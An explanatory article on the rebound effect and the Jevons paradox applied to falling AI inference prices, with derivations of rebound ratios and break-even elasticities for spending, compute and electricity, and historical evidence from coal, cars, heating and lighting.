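# Falling Inference Prices and the Rebound in AI Use: Forecasting Total Compute and Agent Use

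## What are partial rebound and backfire?

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Training is the earlier process that builds the model. Providers measure AI use in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and usually charge by the token. Producing a token takes compute, which is the amount of computation a job requires, measured in arithmetic operations or hours on a standard chip. Better chips and software reduce the compute needed for each token, which tends to lower its price.

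Suppose engineers halve the compute that a token needs. If people kept buying the same number of tokens, total compute would halve. But tokens are now cheaper, so people buy more of them. Energy economists call this response the rebound effect and distinguish two outcomes. In a partial rebound, the extra use cancels some of the saving, but total compute is still lower than it would have been without the efficiency gain. In a backfire, the extra use outweighs the saving, and total compute ends up higher. Backfire is also called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who described it for coal in 1865.

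### From coal to growth theory

Britain depended on coal in the 1860s, and many people feared that it would run out. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons (1865) devoted a chapter to rejecting the popular hope that coal would last longer because improved engines would soon do the same work with less fuel. He called this "wholly a confusion of ideas".

Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of its works times the average amount each one burns. When a blast furnace needs less coal to make a ton of iron, the trade's profits rise, new capital comes in, the price of pig iron falls and buyers want more of it. He held that the number of furnaces eventually grows by more than enough to make up for the lower coal use of each. Where that did not happen within a single trade, he expected that trade's progress to stimulate others that burn coal.

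Jevons also saw that efficiency creates new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam pump wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", as Jevons put it. In less than a century, engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- or fifteen-fold, and steam power came to drain mines and towns and drive the country's machinery. Jevons expected further savings to expand the use of the steam plough and the steamship in the same way. He made an exception for households, which burned about a third of the coal, mostly in open grates that sent four-fifths of the heat up the chimney. He thought most of the coal saved there would stay saved.

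Jevons's best-known figures come from the Scottish iron industry, where coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level while total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. These figures compare two dates, whereas backfire is defined by comparing coal use after the efficiency gain with what it would have been without the gain. Some of the growth in iron output would have happened anyway. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, raise a related difficulty about steam engines. Fuel economy improved together with cranks, governors and other mechanisms that made engines more useful, so it is misleading to credit the growth in coal use to fuel economy alone, and sometimes misleading even to try to separate their effects.

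Jevons was wrong about the exhaustion of coal, since Britain found other sources of energy. Economists then mostly forgot the paradox until the oil crisis of the 1970s, according to *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025), from NPR's Planet Money newsletter. Governments had begun to set efficiency standards for cars and appliances, and wanted to know how much energy the standards would save. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, complained that the US Department of Energy and the staff of the California Energy Commission calculated this mechanically, predicting that a 1 percent rise in efficiency would cut demand by 1 percent. As Ruderman (1988) restated the objection in *Do Appliance Efficiency Standards Really Save Energy?*, a more efficient appliance has the same effect as cheaper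 energy, and people use more of what is cheaper. Khazzoom concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, though selective ones could work alongside higher prices.

In an early reply, *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, Besen and Johnson (1981) argued that a mandatory standard must raise the combined cost of buying and running an appliance. People will then want less of the service, so energy use has to fall. This argument is good for refrigerators under a mandate, but much weaker where efficiency improves without raising the purchase cost.

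Len Brookes, a British economist who wrote on the subject from 1978, made a broader claim about whole economies. In *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect*, Brookes (1990) held that people had known for at least 125 years, since Jevons, that more efficient energy use goes with higher consumption. He also challenged the way savings are calculated. Analysts usually hold energy use per unit of output at some past level, work out what consumption "would have been", and count the difference from actual consumption as the saving. But if output could not have grown as it did without the efficiency gains, this method compares actual consumption with that of an economy that could not have existed.

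Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, formalized the claim using growth theory and named it. The postulate is that, with the real price of energy fixed, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would otherwise be. Saunders found that standard growth models permit this under fairly reasonable conditions, but noted that he had not proved the postulate. In his models, the size of the rebound depends on how easily producers can substitute energy for labour, capital and materials. The models also assume that new technology is free, markets are fully competitive and everyone has a job.

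Sorrell and Dimitropoulos reviewed this literature and were unconvinced that every cost-effective efficiency gain backfires. They found the evidence for that claim indirect and suggestive. They judged backfire more likely for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, especially when producers use them and the gains come early in their spread, and less likely for home insulation. AI inference looks more like the steam engine than like insulation, which is a reason to take backfire seriously. But this is an argument by analogy, and Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, warned that the paradox is extremely difficult to test empirically even for energy.

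### The rebound ratio and the price elasticity

The rebound ratio is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound ratio = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is what the efficiency gain would save if people used the service as much as before. Suppose a company uses 100 chip-hours a day and a software improvement should save 20 of them. Its staff respond by using the model more, so the company ends up using 88. It has saved 12 chip-hours instead of 20, and the ratio is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4, a partial rebound. If it had ended up using 105, the actual saving would have been −5 chip-hours and the ratio 1.25, which is backfire. A ratio of exactly 1 means the gain saved nothing.

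The size of the ratio depends on how much of the response one counts. Direct rebound is the extra use of the service that became cheaper. Indirect rebound is the extra resource use from other goods and services, as when a household spends its heating savings on a flight abroad. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of the two, including the effects of faster growth and of price changes elsewhere.

Direct rebound is the only type with a simple formula, which ties the ratio to the price elasticity of demand. Price elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when the price falls by 1 percent, all else equal. Economists often write it with a minus sign because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but here it is a positive number, e. *The rebound effect* (Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, 2008) combines earlier theory into a rigorous definition, and the working-paper version, *The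 Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006), sets out the steps. Both papers are about energy, but the algebra also applies to compute.

Efficiency is the number of tokens produced per chip-hour. Two identities follow from that definition:

total compute = tokens ÷ efficiency

price of a token = price of a chip-hour ÷ efficiency

Now let efficiency rise by 1 percent.

1. By the second identity, the price of a token falls by about 1 percent.
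2. By the definition of elasticity, people use e percent more tokens.
3. By the first identity, total compute changes by e percent (more tokens) minus 1 percent (less compute for each), or e − 1 percent.
4. With no change in behaviour, compute would have fallen by 1 percent. That is the expected saving. The actual saving is 1 − e percent.
5. The rebound ratio is therefore 1 − (1 − e)/1 = e.

For a small efficiency gain, the direct rebound ratio equals the price elasticity, e. The rebound is partial if e is below 1 (inelastic demand), and the gain backfires if e is above 1 (elastic demand). Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give the example of drivers whose elasticity is 0.1. A 10 percent improvement in fuel efficiency cuts their fuel use by 9 percent, because extra driving offsets a tenth of the expected saving.

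The result rests on three assumptions, and all of them can fail for AI.

The first is that the gain passes fully into the price of the service. If a provider keeps part of the gain as profit, a 1 percent gain lowers the token price by less than 1 percent, and users respond less. The same happens when compute is only part of what the customer pays for. If chip time makes up half the price, a 1 percent gain lowers that price by only half a percent, and the rebound ratio is half the elasticity.

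The formula also assumes that the resource's own price stays fixed, as Saunders's postulate does. In a backfire, demand for chips rises, which may raise the price of a chip-hour and push the token price part of the way back up. A partial rebound puts downward pressure on chip prices because demand for chips falls.

Quality also has to be held constant when measuring the rebound. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that efficient equipment often costs more to buy, so estimates based on energy prices alone tend to exaggerate the rebound. They name computing as a field where the opposite has long been true, because more efficient machines were also better and cheaper. When a new AI model is both cheaper to run and more capable, people use it more for both reasons. The growth that would have happened at an unchanged price is a demand shift and doesn't belong in the elasticity. Dividing the growth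 in tokens by the fall in price without removing that shift overstates the elasticity whenever models improved in the meantime.

### When the price falls tenfold

Steps 1 to 5 hold for gains of about 1 percent. Inference prices can fall by much more than that, and then the ratio and the elasticity diverge.

Suppose that e stays constant however far the price falls, so that the number of tokens is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Let efficiency rise g-fold. The token price drops to 1/g of its old level, and the number of tokens grows by a factor of g^e. Each token needs 1/g as much compute. Total compute is therefore multiplied by

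g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

With unchanged use it would have fallen to 1/g, so the expected saving, as a share of the original total, is 1 − 1/g. The actual saving is 1 − g^(e−1). Putting both into the definition gives

rebound ratio = 1 − (1 − g^(e−1)) ÷ (1 − 1/g) = (g^e − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

With a tenfold gain and e = 0.7, token use grows about fivefold, total compute halves and the ratio is 0.45. If e = 1 instead, use grows tenfold, total compute doesn't change and the ratio is 1. If e = 1.2, use grows nearly sixteenfold, total compute rises by 58 percent and the ratio is 1.65. The table shows total compute as a multiple of its starting level for smaller and larger gains, using elasticities of 0.7 and 1.2.

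| Efficiency gain (g) | Total compute, e = 0.7 | Rebound ratio, e = 0.7 | Total compute, e = 1.2 | Rebound ratio, e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.997 | 0.70 | 1.002 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2.51 | 2.53 |

In each case, users respond to price in the same way in every row, yet the ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.24 in one case and rises from 1.20 to 2.53 in the other. The ratio changes because the expected saving can't exceed the compute in use at the start, while the extra use has no such limit. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends only on the elasticity, so that stays the same from row to row.

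When forecasting total compute, it is better to use the elasticity and recalculate the rebound ratio for each price fall than to reuse a ratio measured earlier. A forecaster who measures a ratio of 0.45 after a tenfold gain and applies it to a hundredfold gain will predict that total compute falls to about 46 percent of its starting level. The elasticity behind that ratio, 0.7, implies a fall to 25 percent, so the forecast is too high. In the backfire case, the forecast is too low. Applying a ratio of 1.65 from a tenfold gain to a hundredfold gain predicts that compute grows 1.6-fold, while the underlying elasticity of 1.2 implies 2.5-fold growth.

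The elasticity can also change. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell report that elasticities of energy demand differ between uses and countries, are larger in the long run than in the short run, and tend to be smaller when prices are low. People also reach a point where they have enough. Few people would heat a house much past 22°C just because the boiler became more efficient. So an elasticity from one price range is a starting point for the next, and a forecaster needs some reason to think it still holds there.

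### DeepSeek and the "Jevons paradox" of January 2025

The idea quickly entered the debate about AI after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek said R1 performed about as well as o1, which the American company OpenAI had released the year before. DeepSeek had reportedly built R1's predecessor, V3, on a budget of $5.6 million. It was also about to charge users less than a tenth of what the American company Anthropic charged for its model Claude, according to *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), a commentary from the Kent Clark Center, an economics centre at the University of Chicago.

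Investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. On Monday, January 27, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 13 percent before the market opened, and Microsoft lost 3.8 percent (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*). That day Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. By Tuesday, Bank of America analysts were using the term in a note to clients (Fortune, 2025).

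Nadella had a stake in the argument, since Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into data centres. His analogy is sound up to a point. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025), a column from the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, compares chips to coal and running algorithms to turning a wheel. But it concludes only that the use of chips could plausibly go up or down, which is a weaker claim than Nadella's.

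Nadella predicted that AI use would "skyrocket", but even a steep rise in use is a backfire only if total compute also rises. If a tenfold price cut came entirely from efficiency and the elasticity were 0.7, people would use five times as many tokens, but producing them would take half as much compute as before. Nvidia's shareholders would then still have had reason to worry about demand for its chips.

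The Kent Clark Center made the same point, replying that the paradox holds only if demand is highly price elastic. It called it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI would rise as much as the argument required. Planet Money illustrated the condition with two examples from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, both about labour. Jets made pilots far more productive, but demand for flights was elastic, and people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. Tractors also made farmers far more productive, but people did not eat much more, and the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 40 percent around 1900 to less than 2 percent today. Whether AI resembles flying or farming depends on how elastic demand is, and neither Nadella nor the Kent Clark Center gave a figure for that.

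## Which total has to rise for cheaper inference to backfire?

A more efficient boiler is clearly meant to save the gas a household burns for warmth. The gain backfires if the household ends up burning more gas than before. Warmer rooms alone would not count as a backfire.

In AI, tokens correspond to the warmth and compute to the gas. The chips that supply the compute run on electricity, and buyers and investors also watch spending on tokens. A claim of backfire can be about spending, compute or electricity, and the same price fall can raise one while lowering another.

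Token use rises after a price fall whenever elasticity is above zero, so a rise in tokens doesn't show that cheaper inference has backfired. Even at an elasticity of 0.1, a fivefold price fall raises token use by 17 percent. If the price fell entirely because each token took less compute, total compute would still drop by about three-quarters.

Some published versions of the Jevons paradox claim only that people buy more of what gets cheaper. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens, gives the Jevons argument for AI as the view that cheaper AI will have more users. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, proposes a "Jevons hypothesis" that organisations will use software to score, rank or check work more often if the cost falls far enough and they have enough unmet demand. Both claims may well be right, but they leave open whether any resource is saved.

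### What makes up the price of a token

The price of a token is the product of three things:

price of a token = compute per token × cost of a unit of compute × margin

The margin here is the price divided by the cost of compute, so it has to cover the seller's staff and other overheads as well as profit. A new chip that does twice as much work per hour as a standard chip counts as two standard chips.

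Compute per token falls when engineers shrink a model or run it more efficiently. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do the latter. A server can store intermediate results instead of recalculating them for every new token. It can process many users' prompts together to keep the chip busy. A small model can also draft text for the large one to check, which lets the large model skip many of its steps.

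A unit of compute costs less when chips do more work per dollar, or when power and buildings get cheaper. The margin falls when sellers compete harder.

Cheaper inference can save compute only if each token takes less compute. If chips halve in price, each token costs less but takes as much chip time as before, so people buy more tokens and total compute rises at any elasticity above zero. A price war has the same effect. Neither case is strictly a rebound, because there was no expected compute saving for the extra use to cancel.

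In the DeepSeek example, a tenfold price cut that came entirely from efficiency would halve total compute at an elasticity of 0.7, because buyers would use five times as many tokens at a tenth of the compute each. If compute per token fell only threefold, and cheaper chips and thinner margins accounted for the rest of the price cut, buyers would still use five times as many tokens, but total compute would rise by two-thirds. An investor reading a price list in January 2025 could not have known which case applied.

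### The break-even elasticity of each total

Let the price fall G-fold and let the elasticity e stay constant, so that the number of tokens grows by a factor of G^e. Let the amount of some resource used per token fall r-fold. The total use of that resource is then multiplied by G^e ÷ r, and it stays the same if G^e = r. Taking logarithms gives

break-even elasticity = log r ÷ log G

For spending, the "resource" per token is the price itself, so r equals G and the break-even elasticity is 1. For compute, r is the fall in compute per token, and the break-even elasticity is the share of the price fall, measured in logarithms, that came from using less compute per token. For electricity, r is the fall in compute per token multiplied by the fall in electricity per unit of compute. For the number of tokens, r is 1 and the break-even elasticity is 0.

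In an illustrative case, a million tokens need 0.6 chip-hours at $2.80 an hour, and the seller charges 1.8 times the cost, or $3.02. Later they need 0.2 chip-hours at $2.00 an hour, and the seller charges 1.5 times the cost, or $0.60. Compute per token has fallen 3-fold, the cost of compute 1.4-fold and the margin 1.2-fold, so the price has fallen 5.04-fold (3 × 1.4 × 1.2). Electricity use per chip-hour has also fallen 1.3-fold, from 1.3 to 1.0 kilowatt-hours, but the fall in the cost of compute already includes that saving. The elasticity is 0.8, and customers initially buy 100 million tokens a day.

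| Daily total | Before | After | Multiple | Break-even elasticity | Rebound ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 million | 365 million | 3.65 | 0 | none |
| Spending | $302 | $219 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Electricity | 78 kWh | 73 kWh | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Compute | 60 chip-hours | 73 chip-hours | 1.22 | 0.68 | 1.32 |

So spending falls by more than a quarter, electricity use falls by 6 percent, and compute rises by 22 percent. The same elasticity and price fall produce a partial rebound in spending and electricity use, but a rebound ratio above 1 in compute.

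Whether the rise in compute counts as backfire depends on whether the question is about the efficiency gain alone or about total compute. The efficiency gain alone would have cut the price 3-fold and reduced total compute to 0.80 of its old level. Cheaper chips and the thinner margin then multiplied that by 1.51, bringing total compute to 1.22 times its old level. An engineer who wants to know whether more efficient software saves compute should therefore still compare the elasticity with 1, and at 0.8 it does save compute. To forecast whether total compute will rise, the comparison should be with 0.68.

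The numbers in this example resemble an estimate by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026). In *The Price of Progress*, they tracked the price of reaching a given score on standard tests. They reasoned that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, sell at close to cost, so their price decline mostly reflects technology. They attributed the extra decline among models as a whole to competition. After dividing out both competition and the falling price of hardware, they attributed the remaining gain of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

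Their figures for the cheapest models at each level of performance imply a break-even elasticity for compute of about 0.70 on a test of graduate-level science questions. On a test of competition mathematics it is only 0.48, because a much larger part of the price fall appears to have come from market competition. These thresholds are rough, because the error bars on the underlying price trends are wide and the algorithmic gain is a residual that includes any effect the other two factors don't capture. They still give good reason not to assume that the threshold for compute is 1.

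The break-even elasticity for electricity can be above 1. In the example, it would be 1.11 if electricity per unit of compute had fallen 2-fold instead of 1.3-fold. At an elasticity of 1.05, spending and compute would then rise while electricity use fell.

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, find a movable threshold in cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners earn their rewards by spending electricity on calculations that have no other use. Some researchers want cryptocurrency miners to do matrix multiplication instead, the basic arithmetic of AI models, and sell the results. The mining reward would then subsidize that arithmetic, lowering its price and increasing the amount people buy. If electricity is the only cost and the reward is small compared with the market, total electricity use rises when the elasticity is above 1.

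Counting chips and other costs changes the threshold. Suppose electricity makes up 80 percent of the cost of mining but 40 percent of the cost of useful computation. Each dollar that moves from mining to useful computation then buys half as much electricity, so the threshold doubles to about 2. The subsidy resembles a cut in margin because it makes computation cheaper without making it more efficient, so all the electricity saved comes from the mining that stops.

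### Published claims use different totals

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies sales of tokens to businesses and software developers. It formally defines the Jevons paradox as a rise in total spending on tokens when the cost of supplying them falls, which requires an elasticity above 1. It assumes that competition keeps the price equal to cost. Elsewhere, the paper describes the paradox as a rise in total compute and energy use, and in the introduction as a rise in the quantity demanded.

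In their model, the spending and compute versions of the paradox are equivalent if costs fall only because each token needs less compute. When chips also get cheaper, compute can rise while spending falls. Demirer and colleagues conclude that short-run demand in the market as a whole is probably not elastic enough for the paradox, which they formally define in terms of spending. Even if they are right and the market elasticity is, say, 0.8, compute in the example above would still rise by 22 percent.

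Environmental writers usually take the total to be electricity use. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) gives an example of direct rebound in which data centres use more energy even as AI hardware becomes more efficient. It also notes that the chipmaker Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023. Shipments are closer to a measure of compute. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains. The review attributes this growth to new uses that the gains encouraged.

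These totals rose in years when AI was spreading anyway, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise the efficiency gains caused. Luccioni and colleagues call it highly plausible that a more efficient model leads to more resource use overall, and they ask technology companies for better data.

Forecasters also can't infer electricity use from compute alone. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's data centres did 550 percent more computation in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6 percent more electricity. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) gives a less favourable comparison, in which workload rose by 340 percent and energy use by 20 to 70 percent. In both cases, a forecast that assumed electricity use grows in step with compute would have been far too high.

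Figures for a single prompt also cause confusion. Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. If every prompt had improved as much, their total electricity use would have risen only if people sent more than 33 times as many. But the median prompt is a poor guide to the total, because a few very long jobs can use a large share of the energy.

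The result also depends on which equipment's electricity use one counts. Counting mainly the active AI chips gives 10,000 prompts per kilowatt-hour. Adding the other processors, idle machines and cooling lowers that to 4,167. A break-even calculation should include them, since a data centre has to power them too.

### Where the energy analogy is weak

Energy economists also have trouble defining the service being consumed. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell ask whether a driver consumes the car journey or the visit at the end of it. They also point out that measuring travel in vehicle-kilometres misses part of the rebound if people respond to better fuel economy by buying heavier cars. Counting tokens similarly misses a move to larger models. But tokens measure the service less well than vehicle-kilometres do for cars, and much less well than temperature does for heating, since a room at 20°C is the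 same service before and after a new boiler is installed.

Even at a single moment, tokens are several different products. Demirer and colleagues describe separate prices for the text a user sends in, the text the model writes, the reasoning it does before answering, and stored text that it reuses. The typical price of text the model writes is three times that of text sent in, and reading stored text is cheapest of all. If a company starts feeding the same long manual to a model repeatedly, its average price and compute per token will both fall without any gain in efficiency.

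The number of tokens used for a task can also vary widely, because a model can answer at once or reason at length first. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive per year, even though tokens were generally getting cheaper.

Measuring the cost of a completed task fixes both problems. The algebra is the same, with compute per task replacing compute per token. If each task in the worked example now takes twice as many tokens, compute per task falls only 1.5-fold and the price of a task 2.52-fold, so the break-even elasticity for compute drops from 0.68 to 0.44. This threshold applies to the elasticity of the number of tasks with respect to the price of a task. If that elasticity is 0.8, the number of tasks roughly doubles, tokens rise 4.2-fold and compute rises by 40 percent.

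The full cost of a task includes more than tokens. Hill points out that automated checks require somebody to set the criteria, prepare the evidence and deal with the exceptions. If a check costs $1 in inference and $1 in human review, a fivefold fall in the price of inference lowers its cost only from $2.00 to $1.20. Users will respond to that 40 percent fall, so an estimate based on token prices alone will understate their sensitivity to price.

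Changes in quality are harder to deal with. A new AI model usually changes other features of the product along with its efficiency, which Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) call a "bundled" improvement in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, stayed fairly level during 2025 while the models people used became more capable. Buyers were getting much of the improvement as better output rather than lower prices.

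Measuring cost per completed task partly solves this problem. Researchers can choose a standard, such as a software fix that passes a set of tests, and track the lowest cost of meeting it each year. The method fails for tasks that no earlier model could complete, because they have no earlier price. It also fails for advice or writing, where people disagree about what counts as complete. This gap is serious because much of the growth in AI use may come from these tasks.

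Demand for heating has a natural limit that demand for AI may lack. Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models have no saturation point, because more compute keeps producing better answers. They expect efficiency gains to go into deeper reasoning and wider use, even if hardware became another ten times more efficient and software a thousand times. This is a good reason not to assume that demand will level off, but it does not show that demand is elastic.

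Suppose each doubling of the compute used on a problem adds the same value for the user. If x is the amount of compute, value grows with log x, and one more unit is worth an amount proportional to 1/x. The user buys compute until another unit is worth only its price, so halving the price doubles x and leaves spending unchanged. The elasticity is therefore exactly 1, even though more compute always adds value. The elasticity would be higher if value grew faster with compute, and lower if it grew more slowly. Cost per completed task is not a useful measure here, because the user is changing how thoroughly the task is done.

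Rebound studies often assume that people respond to a more efficient car just as they would to cheaper fuel, but Gillingham and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether drivers do. The assumption fits metered AI use better. Someone who buys tokens by the million sees one posted price, so they can't respond differently depending on whether it fell because of efficiency, cheaper chips or a thinner margin. This doesn't apply to a person on a flat subscription, who pays nothing extra for another prompt. A lower cost of inference reaches that person through looser usage limits or a better model.

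The last weakness is that the price of the resource may change. A household that buys a new boiler does not affect the price of gas, but AI companies are the main buyers of the chips that run AI, so their demand can affect chip prices. Cost per completed task includes any rise in the cost of a chip-hour but does not show what caused it. The break-even formula still works for any given fall in price, but predicting the size of that fall requires an estimate of chip supply.

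## How often has cheaper use led to backfire before?

A forecaster with no estimate of AI's elasticity can start from other things that became cheaper to use, though their record is mixed. More efficient cars and boilers have usually saved most of the energy that engineers expected. Cheaper light led to backfire in Victorian Britain, but demand there became inelastic after about 1900. Computers' total electricity use rose for decades as they became more efficient, but between 2010 and 2018 data centres did several times as much work with hardly any extra electricity.

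### Driving and heating

Private car travel is the best-studied case. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Sorrell compared 17 studies of driving and put the long-run direct rebound at 10 to 30 percent, although individual estimates ranged from 5 to 87 percent. His best guess for home heating, based on nine studies, was the same but less certain.

Most of these studies measure how much more people drive or heat their homes when doing so costs less. One of the most careful, by the economists Kenneth Small and Kurt van Dender, followed the American states from the 1960s to 2001. People who expect to drive a lot tend to buy efficient cars, which can look like rebound, and the study accounted for this. It estimated the elasticity of driving at 0.045 in the short run and 0.22 in the long run. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, the long-run figure was only 0.11. Richer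 drivers apparently cared less about the cost of fuel, though Sorrell points out that part of the estimated decline rests on a statistically insignificant coefficient.

Gillingham and colleagues kept only recent studies with rigorous methods and found direct rebounds of 5 to 40 percent, mostly below 25. Their selection also shows US gasoline demand becoming less responsive to price, with short-run elasticity falling from 0.21–0.34 in the late 1970s to 0.03–0.08 in 2001–2006. They preferred short-run and medium-run estimates because long-run ones need strong assumptions. But a forecast of AI use several years ahead needs the long-run elasticity, which is probably higher.

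Many of these estimates may also be too high for AI, which keeps getting cheaper, because they cover periods of rising prices. Energy demand tends to respond more to rising prices than to falling ones. British demand, for example, fell five times as much after the price rises of the late 1970s as it rose after the price collapse of the mid-1980s.

Almost all the evidence on rebound comes from households in rich countries. Sorrell found almost no econometric evidence on producers, yet businesses buy much of the AI sold by the token. People with large unmet needs also increase their use more when it gets cheaper. When a government programme gave free solar lamps to an Indian village, daily lighting rose from two hours to four, and the extra use cancelled about half the expected saving. The villagers cooked with the spare kerosene or sold it, so the programme saved no energy overall.

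Apparent backfire can also occur because the new product is better. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that subsidized new refrigerators and air conditioners. Electricity use fell by only 7 percent in homes that replaced a refrigerator, and it rose in homes that replaced an air conditioner. The new refrigerators may have been larger and the new air conditioners quieter. The subsidy also left households with more money.

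### Whole economies

Estimates for whole economies are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies based on computable general equilibrium models, which represent an economy as linked equations for producers, households and trade. Researchers run such a model with and without an efficiency gain and compare the energy use. The rebound averaged 58 percent in these studies and 71 percent in twelve studies that used other methods.

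Some rebound estimates exceed 100 percent. A 5 percent efficiency gain in every industry produced a rebound of about 30 percent in a model of the United Kingdom and more than 130 percent in a model of Scotland. Most of the gap comes from exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its power gets cheaper to produce, it can sell much more.

Economists disagree about how far to trust these numbers. Brockway and colleagues stress that very different methods all point to large rebounds. Some years earlier, Gillingham and colleagues argued that the results of such models depend heavily on what their builders assume. Simulations of the British economy had produced results ranging from negative rebound to massive backfire. Gillingham and colleagues also doubted statistical studies of long historical series, because nobody can observe the same economy without its efficiency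 gains.

Brockway and colleagues concede part of this and call their averages crude. One of the studies behind the 71 percent figure estimates the rebound at −2,716 percent in Brazil and 636 percent in Indonesia. Brockway and colleagues see more promise in an analysis of US data from 1973 to 2016, which found a rebound of about 100 percent after four years. That analysis makes few assumptions in advance, but it treats changes in energy use that are independent of GDP and energy prices as efficiency gains, and those changes may partly reflect other things.

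The disagreement is narrower in practice than it sounds. Gillingham and colleagues guessed that the total rebound would not exceed 60 percent in most cases, which is close to the average from the equilibrium models. For backfire to be routine, rebound would regularly have to exceed 100 percent. The direct estimates are a closer comparison for a forecast of AI compute, because economy-wide rebound also counts extra energy use in the rest of the economy, little of which comes from AI chips.

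### Two centuries of cheaper light

Fuel costs in these studies changed far less than the price of inference has. Lighting is a better guide to what happens when a price falls a hundredfold or more. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) assembled British prices and quantities over three centuries, measuring light in lumen-hours to compare candles, gas, kerosene and electric lamps. A 60-watt bulb gives about 700 lumens, so it takes about 1,400 hours to produce a million lumen-hours. In pounds of the year 2000, that much light cost £8,000 in 1800, £250 in 1900 and £2.50 in 2000.

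Tsao (2010), in *SSL and Human Productivity!*, a presentation on solid-state lighting such as LEDs, fits a single rule to data from several continents and centuries:

use of light = 0.0072 × GDP ÷ price of light

Spending on light is then always 0.72 percent of GDP, so the elasticity is exactly 1 and more efficient lamps save no energy. Tsao and his co-authors projected from past behaviour that the world could use ten times as much light by 2030 and twice as much energy to produce it.

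Fouquet and Pearson doubted that one elasticity could hold at every stage of economic development. The table applies Tsao's rule to their per-person figures for Britain.

| Period | Fall in price | Rise in income | Predicted growth in light use | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 32-fold | 1.8-fold | 59-fold | 232-fold |
| 1900–2000 | 100-fold | 5.3-fold | 531-fold | 51-fold |
| 1800–2000 | 3,200-fold | 9.7-fold | 31,000-fold | 11,800-fold |

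The rule predicts only a quarter of the actual growth in the nineteenth century and ten times the actual growth in the twentieth. Because these errors partly cancel, it is off by a factor of less than three over the full two centuries, which looks small on a chart that spans several orders of magnitude.

Fouquet and Pearson separated the effect of price on lighting use from that of income by estimating both elasticities over every fifty-year window from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008. For each year, they averaged the estimates from all the windows that included it. The price elasticity stayed near 1.2 from 1750 to the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s and was still 1.4 in the 1890s. It fell to 0.9 in the 1900s and 0.4 in the 1940s, then rose to 0.8 in the 1990s. On these estimates, efficiency gains in lighting backfired until about 1900 and have saved energy since.

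The price elasticity of demand for light first rose, while gas networks spread and kerosene brought better light to poorer homes, then fell once lit evenings had become ordinary. A forecaster in the 1870s who applied the elasticity at the time, 1.6, to the hundredfold price fall of the next century would have predicted about 1,600-fold growth from price alone. An elasticity of 0.6, typical of the twentieth century, gives 16-fold growth.

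The exact dates are less reliable than the overall pattern, because averaging over fifty-year windows blurs any turning point by decades. Fouquet and Pearson also left out implausible income elasticities from the 1850s and 1860s, had too little data on the price of lamps, and accept that their results may be artefacts of the method. The fall from above 1 to below 1 is more certain, since the raw totals in the table also support it.

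### Computers and data centres

Prices have fallen even further in computing than in lighting. The price of a transistor has collapsed since the 1960s, yet spending on chips has grown. The number of transistors sold must have risen by a larger factor than the price fell, so the apparent elasticity is greater than 1.

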